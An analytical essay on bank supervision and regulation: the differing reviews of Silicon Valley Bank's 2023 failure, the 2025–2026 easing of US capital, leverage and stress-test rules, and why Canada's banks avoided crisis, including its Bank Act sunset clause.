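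Michelle Bowman, a Federal Reserve governor, had wanted an outside review since June 2023. After succeeding Barr as vice chair for supervision, she hired the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences, ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* reported in March 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* says the aim is to find shortcomings in supervision, not to assign blame. Bowman announced the first findings in her September 18, 2026 speech, *initial findings from independent review of Silicon Valley Bank*.

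| | Federal Reserve review, April 2023 | Starling's first findings, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why SVB failed | Its board and managers did not manage their risks | Unrealized losses above its capital, deposits prone to a run, and poor preparation to borrow from the Federal Reserve |
| What supervisors knew | They underestimated the problems and were slow to act on those they found | They knew or should have known of the main problems by March 2022 |
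| Why they were slow | They sought consensus and ever more evidence, partly because of a change in supervisory policy | A long-standing culture of risk aversion and unclear authority |
| The 2018 and 2019 changes | Lowered standards and impeded supervision | Did not cause the supervisory delay |
| Social media | Helped fuel the run | No evidence that it started or sped up the run |

The disagreement about social media matters least. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 96 percent of the online discussion of the run appeared after the failure had become inevitable. This is good evidence that public posts were not a cause, but venture capitalists could have warned one another by telephone or private message.

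Critics doubt the independence of both reviews. In May 2023 a witness with ties to the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that what the Federal Reserve had released was "both selective and incomplete". The American Action Forum complained in *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* that Barr's review blamed the 2018 reform instead of inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rate increases. Higher rates caused the losses on the securities, but most other banks survived the same rates.

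Warren objected to Starling because of its connections to Randal Quarles, who held Bowman's post of vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021. A letter to Bowman that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in June called Quarles the architect of the 2019 deregulation and noted that Bowman had voted for it. A July letter to the Federal Reserve's inspector general questioned whether a further review was a waste of money and said that Starling had reportedly asked for two extensions. Starling's founder, Stephen Scott, told American Banker, "Our focus is on facts, not politics, and on problems, not people" (*Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*).

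After the September announcement, Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history". The Federal Reserve had not yet released the full report (NBC Palm Springs, *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse*, 2026), so the findings were hard to check. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary work as an assessment of three earlier government reviews.

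### Did the looser rules allow the risk?

The 2023 review calculated how SVB would have done under the old rules. At the end of December 2022, SVB would have had 91 percent of the liquid assets that the full liquidity rule required, a shortfall of about $8 billion. By the end of February 2023, it would have had 83 percent, a shortfall of about $14 billion. It would have missed the full requirement in every month from March 2022 on and would have had to publish the ratio each quarter, so it would probably have had to act well before March 2023.

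The old rule might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. Based on the February figures, it would have required about $80 billion of liquid assets, but depositors withdrew or were expected to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days. The rule also required banks to be able to turn their liquid assets into cash and to test this periodically, which might have helped more.

SVB might also have avoided the full rule, which would have applied only because the bank's foreign exposure had passed $10 billion in 2020. The review acknowledges that SVB might have deliberately stayed below that threshold. It would then have faced the version that was 70 percent as strict, which the Federal Reserve calculated it would have met throughout the year before it failed. SVB would also have met the net stable funding ratio, a companion rule with a one-year horizon.

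The old capital rules would probably have made less difference. They would have cut SVB's main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 percent by counting losses on available-for-sale securities. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (2023) points out that a bank needed only 6.5 percent to count as well capitalized. About 85 percent of SVB's securities losses were in its held-to-maturity portfolio, and the old rules ignored those losses too. One study the report cites found that banks were more likely to classify a security as held to maturity if losses on available-for-sale securities counted against their capital. SVB might therefore have hidden even more of its losses under the old rules.

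Annual stress tests would have drawn officials' attention to SVB sooner, but the Federal Reserve's 2022 test assumed a recession with very low interest rates, so it would have missed the danger from rising rates that ruined the bank. SVB's own tests might have caught it, since the old rules would have required the bank to examine risks specific to its business.

The 2023 review therefore establishes that the changes removed requirements that might have made SVB safer, but it warns that dividing the blame on the evidence of a single failure is "quite difficult". Starling's first findings, as Bowman and the press described them, concern why supervisors were slow and largely do not address this question. Looser rules can lead a bank to take on more risk even if they have no effect on its examiners.

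### Did the changes slow the supervisors?

In July 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision program from $50 billion to $100 billion. The Fed says this delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. During that time the bank roughly tripled in size while a team of about eight people supervised it. The team grew to 20 after SVB entered the large-bank program in 2021. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

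The new thresholds also discouraged examiners from preparing early. Staff told the 2023 reviewers that senior officials worried about supervisors imposing large-bank requirements before SVB reached $100 billion. When it did, the new team inherited good ratings that it was reluctant to overturn. SVB's liquidity had the top rating, "strong", in May 2021. In November, examiners found six weaknesses in how it managed liquidity, but they hesitated to downgrade a bank they had called satisfactory in July.

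Barr also claimed that a change in attitude under Quarles slowed supervisors down. His evidence is mainly interviews in which staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing them. The reviewers found no formal policy that required this, but they found one case, in 2021, where staff told SVB to expect an enforcement action over its information technology and then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.

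Starling describes much the same behaviour but explains it differently. Some staff thought it was safer to do nothing unless they were certain they were right, and it was unclear who could make the final decision. Bowman says this culture was long-standing and that no directive from Quarles caused the delay. Quarles left the post in October 2021, before the worst of SVB's problems were apparent.

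His departure is weaker evidence than it looks, because examiners can keep their habits after the official who encouraged them leaves. But supervision was also slow before 2018. Examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision had recorded Washington Mutual's problems for years without acting, and Barr's reviewers noted that earlier reviews of the Federal Reserve had raised many of the same issues. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how quickly examiners acted on similar problems before and after 2018. Neither review has published such a comparison.

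The accounts also partly concern different periods. Starling's finding covers the year after March 2022, when the higher threshold no longer kept SVB out of the large-bank program. The three-year delay came earlier, while SVB was growing fastest. Starling could be right that the 2018 changes did not cause the later hesitation, but they still postponed the closer supervision that might have caught the problem sooner.

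The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) supports the view that the earlier period mattered. It found that supervision had not adapted as the bank grew, that officials handled the move to the large-bank program badly, and that examiners should have examined the risk from rising rates more closely. Examiners did not downgrade SVB until August 2022. Officials then spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they could deliver it.

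In October 2026 Bowman gave a further reason for the failure of supervision. According to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*, she said that none of the 54 formal criticisms examiners had made of SVB since 2019 addressed its core financial risks. That claim is hard to accept as stated, because the 54 included the six on liquidity and one in November 2022 on how SVB modelled interest rate risk. Kupiec (2023) had made a narrower version of the argument in Senate testimony, saying that the criticisms addressed models, limits and procedures when they should have addressed the losses and the unstable deposits. On that reading, examiners had told SVB to improve its stress tests but not to hold more cash.

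Amit Seru, one of the economists who compared state and federal examiners, argues in a newspaper column that both reviews point to a problem with incentives. A supervisor who acts and is wrong faces criticism from politicians and bankers. If the supervisor waits, the problem may go away, and if it doesn't, it will be hard to say who was responsible. He thinks Bowman's plans for clearer lines of authority do not fully solve this, and that the Federal Reserve should protect supervisors who make reasonable decisions that turn out badly.

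Starling's second report, published on November 30, 2026, adds evidence that the danger was visible early. According to PYMNTS's *New SVB Report Says Finance Risks Can't Be Handled at Meetings Speed*, SVB's improved liquidity model projected in April 2022 that the bank would be $35 billion short of cash after 30 days of stress. Managers changed the assumptions in their interest rate model that same month. Starling's remaining reports are due in 2027.

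## The easing of post-2008 bank rules in 2025 and 2026

Silicon Valley Bank's failure at first pushed US regulators toward stricter rules. In July 2023, four months after the collapse, Barr proposed higher capital requirements for more than 30 banks with over $100 billion of assets. By December 2026 the Federal Reserve had loosened two other sets of rules for the largest banks and was preparing to lower their capital requirements too. It is too early to tell whether the easing will do harm.

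### The 2023 plan and how the banks defeated it

Barr's plan would have implemented the last part of Basel III, which changes how banks measure the risks of their lending, trading and operations. Estimates of how much it would have raised capital requirements differ because they cover different banks. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) gives 16 percent for all the affected companies, while cash.ch's *Grossbanken müssen laut Fed künftig weniger Kapital vorhalten* gives about 19 percent for the big banks. Some banks expected as much as 20 percent.

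The banks argued that they already had enough capital. They threatened to sue, won over many members of Congress and divided the regulators, according to Zawya's *Wall Street's bank capital victory in sight but hurdles remain*. In September 2024 Barr outlined a milder version that would have raised requirements for the largest banks by 9 percent, but regulators had not adopted it when the Trump administration took office. Bowman then took over from Barr, who remained a governor.

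Fading memories can't explain much of the easing, because the campaign began within months of several large bank failures, when banks should have had unusually little influence. It still succeeded, helped by a change of president.

### What regulators changed

| Date | Change | Federal Reserve vote | Estimated cut for the largest banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2025 | Final leverage rule | Barr dissented | Under 2% of tier 1 capital at parent companies |
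| March 19, 2026 | Proposals on Basel III and the surcharge | 6–1 | 2.4% of common equity tier 1 |
| September 30, 2026 | Final stress-test changes | 6–1 | A further 2.4%, as first proposed |

Common equity tier 1 is the strictest measure of a bank's capital and consists mainly of shareholders' money. Tier 1 is slightly broader.

A leverage requirement sets a bank's minimum capital as a share of all its assets, whether safe or risky. The eight largest American banks had a requirement of 5 percent, a basic 3 percent plus an extra 2 percent. The new rule replaces the extra 2 percent with half of each bank's surcharge, the additional capital it must hold because its failure would endanger other firms (Axios, *Bank regulators propose easing capital rule, a win for Wall Street*, 2025). *Courting Crisis* (Kress et al., 2026) calculates that the average requirement fell to 3.9 percent on April 1,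 2026. At that level, a bank holding only the minimum could have assets of almost 26 times its capital, up from 20 times. The requirement for these banks' deposit-taking subsidiaries is at most 4 percent (Infobae, *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital*, 2026).

The March 2026 package contained three proposals. One would have the largest banks measure risk in a single way, instead of two ways with the stricter result applying. Another would lower those banks' capital surcharge. The third would ease the standard rules for most other banks. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reports that the FDIC's three-member board approved the package unanimously. Including the stress-test changes, capital requirements would fall by 5.2 percent for large regional banks and by 7.8 percent for banks with under $100 billion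 of assets.

The package also tightens one rule that the Federal Reserve had loosened in 2019. Large regional banks would again have to subtract unrealized losses on available-for-sale securities from their capital, and would have five years to adjust. They could still leave out losses on securities they intend to hold to maturity, which made up most of Silicon Valley Bank's losses.

Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Bowman told Congress on December 1, 2026, that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final capital rules that month. The rules were still proposals in early December, and banks were asking for changes, such as dropping a capital requirement for credit lines that customers haven't used. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) explains that a bank would need capital against 10 percent of such a line, so an unused credit card limit of $10,000 would count as $1,000 of lending.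 Banks now need no capital for these lines because they can cancel them at any time, but regulators doubt that banks would do so in a crisis.

The Federal Reserve has finalized changes to its annual stress tests, which estimate how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession and determine part of their capital requirements. It will now average the results over two years and seek public comment on its models and scenarios annually, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. If a bank's results call for a buffer of 3 percent one year and 5 percent the next, it will need 4 percent. Averaging makes it easier for banks to plan, but requirements will respond more slowly when a bank becomes riskier.

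Barr thinks public comment will make the stress tests stagnate. In his *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), he complained that the Federal Reserve was already freezing banks' buffers at outdated levels instead of using the 2026 results. Banks can also study a published model and shift toward assets it treats leniently. *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026) reports that the industry was satisfied enough with the new process that on December 3 it dropped a lawsuit over the tests.

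Supervision has shrunk too. Barr said in March 2026 that the Federal Reserve had cut its supervisory staff by over 30 percent. On December 4 regulators finished revising their bank ratings to focus on "material" risks. *Feds Revamp Bank Ratings To Focus On 'Material' Risks* (Hill, 2026) describes the change as part of a wider move away from nonfinancial concerns. Bowman's complaint that examiners missed Silicon Valley Bank's core financial risks is a reason to redirect examiners, but not obviously a reason to employ fewer. None of the published capital figures includes the effect of having fewer examiners.

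### Why the cut is both 2.4 and 4.8 percent

Federal Reserve staff explained the two figures in a memo to the board. In *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026), they broke down the change for the largest and most international banks:

| Change | Effect on required common equity tier 1 |
|---|---|
| Basel III proposal | +1.4% |
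| Surcharge proposal | −3.8% |
| **March proposals alone** | **−2.4%** |
| Stress tests: smaller projected trading and operational losses | −4.3% |
| Stress tests: other changes | +1.9% |
| **March proposals and stress tests** | **−4.8%** |

The larger figure is a better guide to the whole easing. The Basel III proposal raises requirements for trading and operational risk, and the stress-test changes lower them for the same risks. Staff say the old system partly counted these risks twice. The 2.4 percent figure includes the increase but not the reduction meant to offset it.

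A third figure, a 6.0 percent reduction in tier 1 capital, also includes the leverage rule, and Barr puts it at $60 billion. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) puts the 4.8 percent cut at about $42.1 billion, while Kress and his co-authors put it at nearly $88 billion. The larger estimate is hard to reconcile with that percentage, because Barr values the 3.8 percent surcharge cut at $33 billion, and at that rate 4.8 percent comes to about $42 billion.

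### A 4.8 percent cut on one balance sheet

Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of assets: $300 billion of cash and government bonds, $300 billion of mortgages and $400 billion of company loans. Capital rules give safer assets less weight. If the weights are 0, 50 and 100 percent, the bank has $550 billion of risk-weighted assets. If it must hold capital equal to 10 percent of that, it needs $55 billion.

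A 4.8 percent cut lowers a bank's $55 billion capital requirement by $2.6 billion, to $52.4 billion. The required ratio falls from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent, not to 5.2 percent. Suppose the bank has $66 billion of capital and wants to stay $11 billion above its requirement. It can pay the $2.6 billion to shareholders, or keep it and use borrowed funds to make about $28 billion of new loans to companies.

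| | Before | Pays shareholders | Lends more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $1,000bn | $997.4bn | $1,027.7bn |
| Risk-weighted assets | $550bn | $550bn | $577.7bn |
| Required capital | $55bn | $52.4bn | $55bn |
| Actual capital | $66bn | $63.4bn | $66bn |
| Leverage | 15.2 | 15.7 | 15.6 |

Before the cut, a 6.6 percent fall in the bank's assets would have wiped out its shareholders. If the bank pays out capital to its shareholders after the cut, a fall of about 6.4 percent would be enough. The change is small for one bank, but the eight largest hold roughly 60 percent of American banking assets, and many of them would make the change at the same time.

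### The case for easing

Bowman argues that some requirements are too high for the risks they cover, and the old leverage rule is her clearest example. The bank above needed $50 billion in capital under that rule, less than the $55 billion that the risk-based rule required. If it borrowed $200 billion to buy government bonds, perhaps because other investors were selling them in a panic, its risk-based requirement would stay the same, but its leverage requirement would rise to $60 billion. A rule meant as a backstop would then discourage the bank from holding some of the safest assets available. With a leverage requirement of 3.9 percent, the bank would need only $46.8 billion after buying the bonds, and the risk-based rule would still be the stricter one.

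The surcharge has a similar flaw. It depends partly on a bank's size in dollars, so inflation and economic growth can raise it even when the bank's share of the market stays the same. The proposal would correct for some past growth and adjust the formula every year. The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest banks, wants a deeper cut. Its paper *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* points out that the economy has grown 91 percent in dollar terms since the end of 2012. That growth is a good reason to index the surcharge, but the size of the correction depends heavily on the starting year.

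Supporters also say that high requirements have pushed mortgages and business loans toward less regulated lenders. If a bank needs a lot of capital to make a safe loan, a non-bank firm, which bank examiners do not oversee, can offer the borrower a lower rate. Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, said that the new rules would reduce the incentive to move lending outside banks. In response to complaints that the rules depart from Basel III, she noted that the biggest departure, a ban on banks using their own models for credit risk, makes American requirements stricter than those abroad.

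Supporters of the easing say banks would remain strong. Federal Reserve staff calculate that large banks have more than doubled their capital since the financial crisis, adding over $1 trillion. In *Large Bank Capital and Reality*, the Financial Services Forum estimates that a $40 billion cut would return requirements to about their level at the end of 2024. Morgan Stanley analysts cited by cash.ch think the big banks have $175 billion more capital than they need. But that surplus weakens the claim that capital rules are holding back lending, since banks could already lend against it.

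### The case against

Barr agrees with several of the changes, including measuring a bank's size over the whole year so that a bank can't lower its surcharge by shrinking briefly in December. His main objection is that regulators could have made these improvements without reducing capital overall. In his *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), he called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise".

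Barr is especially critical of how the proposed surcharge would treat short-term borrowing from financial markets, which can vanish in a run. The Federal Reserve had meant this borrowing to account for 20 percent of a bank's score, but its share rose to about 30 percent, and the proposal would bring it back to 20. Barr thinks the higher share shows that the danger was greater than the Federal Reserve had realized. Between 2016 and 2024, the banks' short-term borrowing grew from about 30 to 40 percent of their risk-weighted assets. His argument is convincing here, since economic growth can't explain a rise in that ratio.

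Barr counts more than 20 places where the proposal is materially weaker than Basel III. One concerns trading. Suppose the standard formula requires $10 billion of capital for a bank's trading business. If the bank's own model gives $4 billion, Basel III uses a floor based on the formula to limit how far the requirement can fall. The American proposal has no such floor, and it lets the bank use the formula's $10 billion if its model gives $14 billion. Barr fears that other countries would copy these concessions in a "race to the bottom".

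Barr also objects to the order of the changes. When regulators loosened the leverage rule, supporters said the effect would be small because the risk-based rules were strong. Less than four months later, regulators proposed loosening those too. In his earlier dissent, Barr (2025) argued that the looser leverage rule weakened the largest banks "without a clear offsetting benefit". Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* reports that Fitch Ratings expects no sharp fall in capital soon but warns that gradual easing could erode it over several years.

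Kress and his co-authors doubt that lower requirements will produce more lending. The largest banks bought back a record $33 billion of their shares in the first quarter of 2026, which the three attribute directly to the easing, though high profits can also lead to buybacks. They also note that banks gained market share from other lenders between 2011 and 2016, while banks' capital requirements were rising. That is evidence against the view that capital rules pushed a large share of lending out of banks, but it doesn't rule out a shift in particular businesses such as mortgages. They would rather extend regulation to the other lenders than relax it for banks.

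Critics also worry about private credit, which is lending to companies by investment funds instead of banks. Schroeder (2026), in *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks*, reports that they object to weakening banks' defences while these risks are growing. Supporters can treat the growth of private credit as a reason to ease the rules, because lower capital requirements might bring some of the loans back to banks. But many of the funds borrow from banks, so if they fail to repay, the losses will reach banks that may by then have less capital.

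### Is capital returning to its 2007 level?

By risk-based measures, the easing leaves bank capital well above its 2007 level, contrary to one of the stronger charges against it. Scott (2023), who opposed Barr's plan, told Congress that American banks' common equity tier 1 averaged 8.25 percent of risk-weighted assets from 2001 to 2007 and had reached 12.81 percent by early 2023. Kress and his co-authors, who oppose the easing, expect it to reduce the ratio from 13.4 to about 12.9 percent, which would still be more than 50 percent above the pre-crisis average. Returning to that average would require a 38 percent cut from 13.4. Regulators defined this kind of capital only after the crisis, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

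The charge is closer to the truth for the minimum leverage requirement. Kress and his co-authors project that the requirement will average 3.7 percent by the end of 2027 if the March proposals become final. That would permit assets of 27 times capital, close to what some investment banks had in 1998. But the banks' actual ratio is now about 6 percent, or assets of roughly 17 times capital, and the risk-based rules would stop many of them from reaching the limit. Bowman's own comparison, with 2019, is more plausible than one with 2007.

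### Britain, the European Union and Switzerland

Britain also eased in December 2025, when the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for banks' tier 1 capital from 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. The European Union postponed its version of the Basel III trading rules until 2027, partly to avoid holding its banks to stricter rules than American banks face. Switzerland moved toward stricter rules after Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023. In June 2025 its government proposed requiring UBS, which had taken over Credit Suisse, to fully back its foreign subsidiaries with capital. The collapse may explain the Swiss decision, but the United States also had large bank failures in March 2023 and chose to ease its rules.

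### Which arguments depend on the calm

Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, came closest to citing the long period of stability as a reason to ease the rules. In his *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals by Chair Jerome H. Powell* (2026), he credited the post-crisis rules with making banks safer, then added that "it has been almost two decades since the crisis" and that some of the rules might need adjusting. The passage of time is a reason to review a rule, but it is little evidence of whether the rule is too strict. Powell also said that regulators had learned more about how the rules work.

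Opponents of the easing cite the same period of stability. In *Statement*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, Valdés Viera (2026) credits the current capital buffers with helping banks withstand recent shocks. This argument has the same weakness as supporters' appeals to stability, because banks might have survived with somewhat smaller buffers.

Most of Bowman's arguments would apply equally in a turbulent decade. A leverage rule that discourages banks from holding government bonds is flawed whether or not there has been a crisis, and so is a surcharge that rises with inflation. Researchers can test the claim that requirements push loans to other lenders by using data on who lends. Each argument supports changing a particular rule, but none shows that total capital should fall, because regulators could have offset the reductions by raising other requirements.

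The argument that banks have far more capital than in 2007 depends less directly on the calm. But exceeding the 2007 level doesn't show that banks have enough capital, because that level proved far too low in 2008. Kress and his co-authors cite studies that put the best capital ratio as high as 31 percent. The regulators consider 12.9 percent to be within the optimal range, but the estimates vary too widely to justify much confidence in any particular number.

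## Canada's long quiet period without a collapse

Canada loosened many of the same rules as the United States, and it let banks buy securities dealers 12 years before the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Yet it had no systemic banking crisis in 2008. If loosening the rules after a long calm reliably led to a crisis, Canada should have had one. (Amounts in this section are in Canadian dollars.)

### The record since the 1920s

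The Home Bank failed in 1923, and no other Canadian bank did until 1985. According to the Bank of Canada's *The Bank Failures of September 1985* (2010), larger banks took over the few that got into serious difficulty in those years, and neither depositors nor other creditors suffered. The American figures below combine the totals given earlier. The Canadian figures from 1970 on come from the Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation's *History of failures*.

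| Years | US bank failures | Canadian bank failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1930–33 | 9,096 | 0 |
| 1934–79 | 566 | 0 |
| 1980–94 | 1,503 | 4 |
| 1995–99 | 22 | 0 |

Raw counts of bank failures exaggerate the difference between the two countries, because the United States had thousands of small banks and Canada had a handful of large ones. Counting systemic crises is fairer. *The Political Foundations of Scarce and Unstable Credit* (Calomiris and Haber, 2013) counts 12 in the United States since 1840 and none in Canada. Columbia Business School's *Fragile Design*, which covers the same research, lists 17 severe American crises and two minor Canadian ones, the second in 1839.

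Other Canadian lenders did much worse. The Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation handled 43 failures between 1970 and 1996, and 39 of them were trust, loan and mortgage companies, many of which specialized in home loans much as American thrifts did. It lists no failures since then.

### What Canada loosened

*The Canadian Banking System* (Freedman, 1998) describes how Parliament gave banks new powers in stages. In 1954 Parliament let them make government-insured mortgages. In 1967 it let them make uninsured ones and removed a 6 percent ceiling on loan rates, which had pushed banks out of mortgage lending once market rates rose above it. It also tightened some rules that year, forbidding banks to agree on interest rates with one another and barring any person or group from owning more than 10 percent of a bank's shares. In 1980 it let foreign banks open Canadian subsidiaries.

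The largest change came in 1987, when federal and Ontario laws removed the Canadian equivalent of Glass-Steagall. Banks could already underwrite government bonds and trade securities for customers, but law and custom had kept them out of much of the rest of the securities business. Banks soon bought the established dealers, and Finance Canada later reported that they owned all the large full-service ones. In 1992 banks also gained the right to own trust companies and insurers.

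### The failures of 1985

Canada tightened supervision in the same period because two Alberta banks had failed. The Canadian Commercial Bank and the Northland Bank, both founded in 1975, lent heavily to oil, gas and property businesses in the west. A recession there in the early 1980s damaged their loans, and large depositors began to withdraw their money. In March 1985 six big banks and two levels of government arranged a rescue of Canadian Commercial. By the end of August the Bank of Canada had lent it $1.3 billion and Northland $0.5 billion. The authorities closed both banks on September 1.

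The two banks held only three-quarters of 1 percent of the banking system's assets, but two others that relied on similar deposits then needed loans from the Bank of Canada and eventually merged with larger banks.

Sixty-two years without a bank failure had also left people unprepared for one. The Bank of Canada says virtually everyone, even financial experts, believed a certified cheque was a final payment. When Northland closed, the Royal Bank, which handled its payments, sent back the cheques it had received from other institutions the previous Friday. People who had deposited those cheques lost the credit, which left some accounts overdrawn, and the people who had written them learned that they still owed the money.

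An official inquiry blamed managers, directors, auditors and regulators, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Estey Commission*. In 1987 the government merged the office of the inspector of banks with the department that supervised insurers to create the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI). Earlier reforms had also followed failures. Financial History (2021) recounts that a 1923 review of the banking law rejected government supervision, the Home Bank collapsed shortly afterward, and Parliament created the inspector's office the next year. Canada introduced deposit insurance in 1967, after two small finance companies failed.

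Canada therefore fits the half of the regulatory cycle in which officials tighten regulation after failures. But when it widened banks' powers in 1987, it also strengthened supervision, whereas the United States had given its thrifts new powers while the agencies examining them were losing staff.

### Why the banks survived 2008

Calomiris and Haber emphasize Canada's large banks with branches across the country. Suppose ten towns each have a bank with $100 million of assets and $5 million of capital. If a bad harvest costs one town's bank $10 million, that bank fails. A single bank serving all ten towns would have $50 million of capital and would survive the same loss. But a national slump that cost $6 million in every town would ruin the single bank too. The Alberta failures support the argument for nationwide branches, since those banks were unusually dependent on one region.

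In their account, Canada kept this structure for political reasons. Canada's 1867 constitution gave the national government control over banking. American states chartered their own banks and had little to gain from letting in banks from other states, and small local bankers allied with farmers to keep out large banks. Canadian farmers had similar complaints, but to change the law they had to win over both the House of Commons and an appointed Senate.

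Calomiris and Haber point out that Canada avoided crises for much of its history with little regulation, and had no central bank until 1935. This makes Canada a less useful test of deregulation. If its stability came mainly from the structure of its banks, loosening other rules might do little harm there but much more in a country with weaker banks.

Branches alone can't explain why Canada avoided a collapse in 2008, however, because by 1994 American banks could also open branches nationwide. Calomiris and Haber argue that politics still encouraged risky lending in the United States, because merging banks needed the support of community groups and promised them loans in return. They also blame Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, for lowering lending standards across the market. The argument about mergers fits some banks but not the independent subprime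 lenders, which did not need regulators to approve bank mergers.

Bordo, Redish and Rockoff (2014), in *Why didn’t Canada have a banking crisis in 2008*, also trace the difference back to the early 19th century but connect it more directly to the crisis. They argue that Canada's large banks absorbed mortgage lending and investment banking, and that one main regulator watched over them. America's fragmented banks left more room for investment banks and money market funds, and several agencies competed to regulate the system. On this view, the liberalisation of 1987 may have made Canada safer by moving securities dealers into groups that OSFI supervised. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers remained outside the banking system until they collapsed. (OSFI is not quite a single regulator, because the provinces still regulate securities dealing and most credit unions.)

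OSFI also limited leverage more strictly. Before the crisis, a Canadian bank's assets generally could not exceed 20 times its capital, or 23 times with permission. The limit covered the whole banking group, whereas no such cap applied to the parent companies of the American investment banks. Some long-term debt counted as capital, so the limit was less strict than it sounds.

Mortgage rules protected the banks too. A borrower whose down payment is below 20 percent must buy insurance that the federal government backs, so taxpayers bear much of the risk on those loans. Banks also kept most of their mortgages instead of selling them, which gave them more reason to check whether borrowers could pay. But these standards also slipped in 2006, when insurers began covering 40-year mortgages with no down payment. The government announced in July 2008 that it would stop backing such loans, so they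 had only about two years to build up. Canada may have been lucky that the American crisis came before there were more of them.

Canada had all these features at once, so its experience alone can't show how much each contributed. The leverage limit and the mortgage rules relate most directly to what went wrong elsewhere in 2008.

### A law that expires

The Government of Canada's *Bank Act* (2026) contains a sunset clause that bars banks from carrying on business after June 30, 2033. Parliament has to pass a law to move the date, though the cabinet can extend it once by up to six months, and there is a further grace period if an election intervenes. No government would let every bank close, so the clause forces ministers to bring a bill to Parliament.

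The renewal bill gives everyone a chance to propose other changes. Before the 1997 renewal, the finance department published its proposals in June 1996 and took comments until the end of August. The House of Commons Finance Committee then heard 35 witnesses and received 50 written submissions.

The clause required renewal every ten years until 1992 and every five years after that, but Parliament has often been late. The major revisions of 1954, 1967 and 1980 came 13 years apart.

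Most of the scheduled revisions loosened the rules. Freedman says a principal aim, especially from 1967, was to increase competition. The creation of the inspector's office in 1924 and the liberalisation of 1987 both came outside the schedule. The clause has therefore done little to prevent deregulation. Its main benefit has been to get old rules removed sooner. Parliament removed the loan ceiling soon after market rates passed it in the mid-1960s, whereas Congress did not begin to phase out Regulation Q until 14 years after it started to bind.

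Calomiris and Haber think the threat of expiry also discourages banks from exploiting their market power. But they note that reviews give bankers a say in writing the new law, so each review is also an opportunity to lobby.

Parliament has recently renewed the Bank Act without the full review. Insurance Portal's *Review of the Bank Act postponed to 2033* reports that the government postponed a review due in 2023, first to 2025, then to 2026 and finally to 2033. That will be 15 years after the last set of amendments from a review, most of which were still not in force when the law firm Torys wrote *Budget 2025 implementation*.

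### Canadian rules in 2025 and 2026

The law that moved the date to 2033 received royal assent on March 26, 2026. It also changes the limits on financial institutions' borrowing, lending and investments, but those changes were not yet in force in May, according to the Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026). The law extends supervision in one area. According to Christensen in *Budget 2025*, the Bank of Canada will oversee companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency.

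Much of the government's agenda concerns competition, which has long been weak. An earlier Finance Canada paper reported only two new domestic bank charters since 1987, compared with 207 new American bank charters in 1997 alone. In its November 2025 budget, the government promised to limit fees for moving accounts and to make it easier for small banks to raise deposits through brokers. Brokered deposits help banks with few branches compete, but they also let America's insolvent thrifts grow quickly in the 1980s. The plan will be safer if OSFI restricts how fast weak banks can grow using brokered deposits.

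Canada has also delayed an increase in capital requirements. Large banks that use their own risk models cannot report risk-weighted assets below 67.5 percent of what the standard formula gives. That floor was due to rise to 72.5 percent, but in February 2025 OSFI postponed the increase indefinitely while it waited to see what other countries would do. For a bank with $400 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard formula, the minimum is therefore $270 billion instead of $290 billion. At a 10 percent capital requirement, this lowers the minimum capital by $2 billion. The delay resembles the "race to the bottom" that Barr feared, though OSFI postponed an increase rather than cutting an existing requirement.

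### How much the calm proves

Canadian banks received more help in 2008 than their reputation suggests. None failed or took capital from the government, but a federal agency bought about $69 billion of insured mortgages from them and the Bank of Canada lent them tens of billions more. In 2012 the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research institute, estimated that total support, including loans from the US Federal Reserve, peaked at $114 billion in March 2009, or about 7 percent of GDP. The government already insured the mortgages, so buying them added little risk, and the banks repaid the loans. The support is therefore weak evidence that the banks were insolvent, but nobody knows whether they could have survived a run without it.

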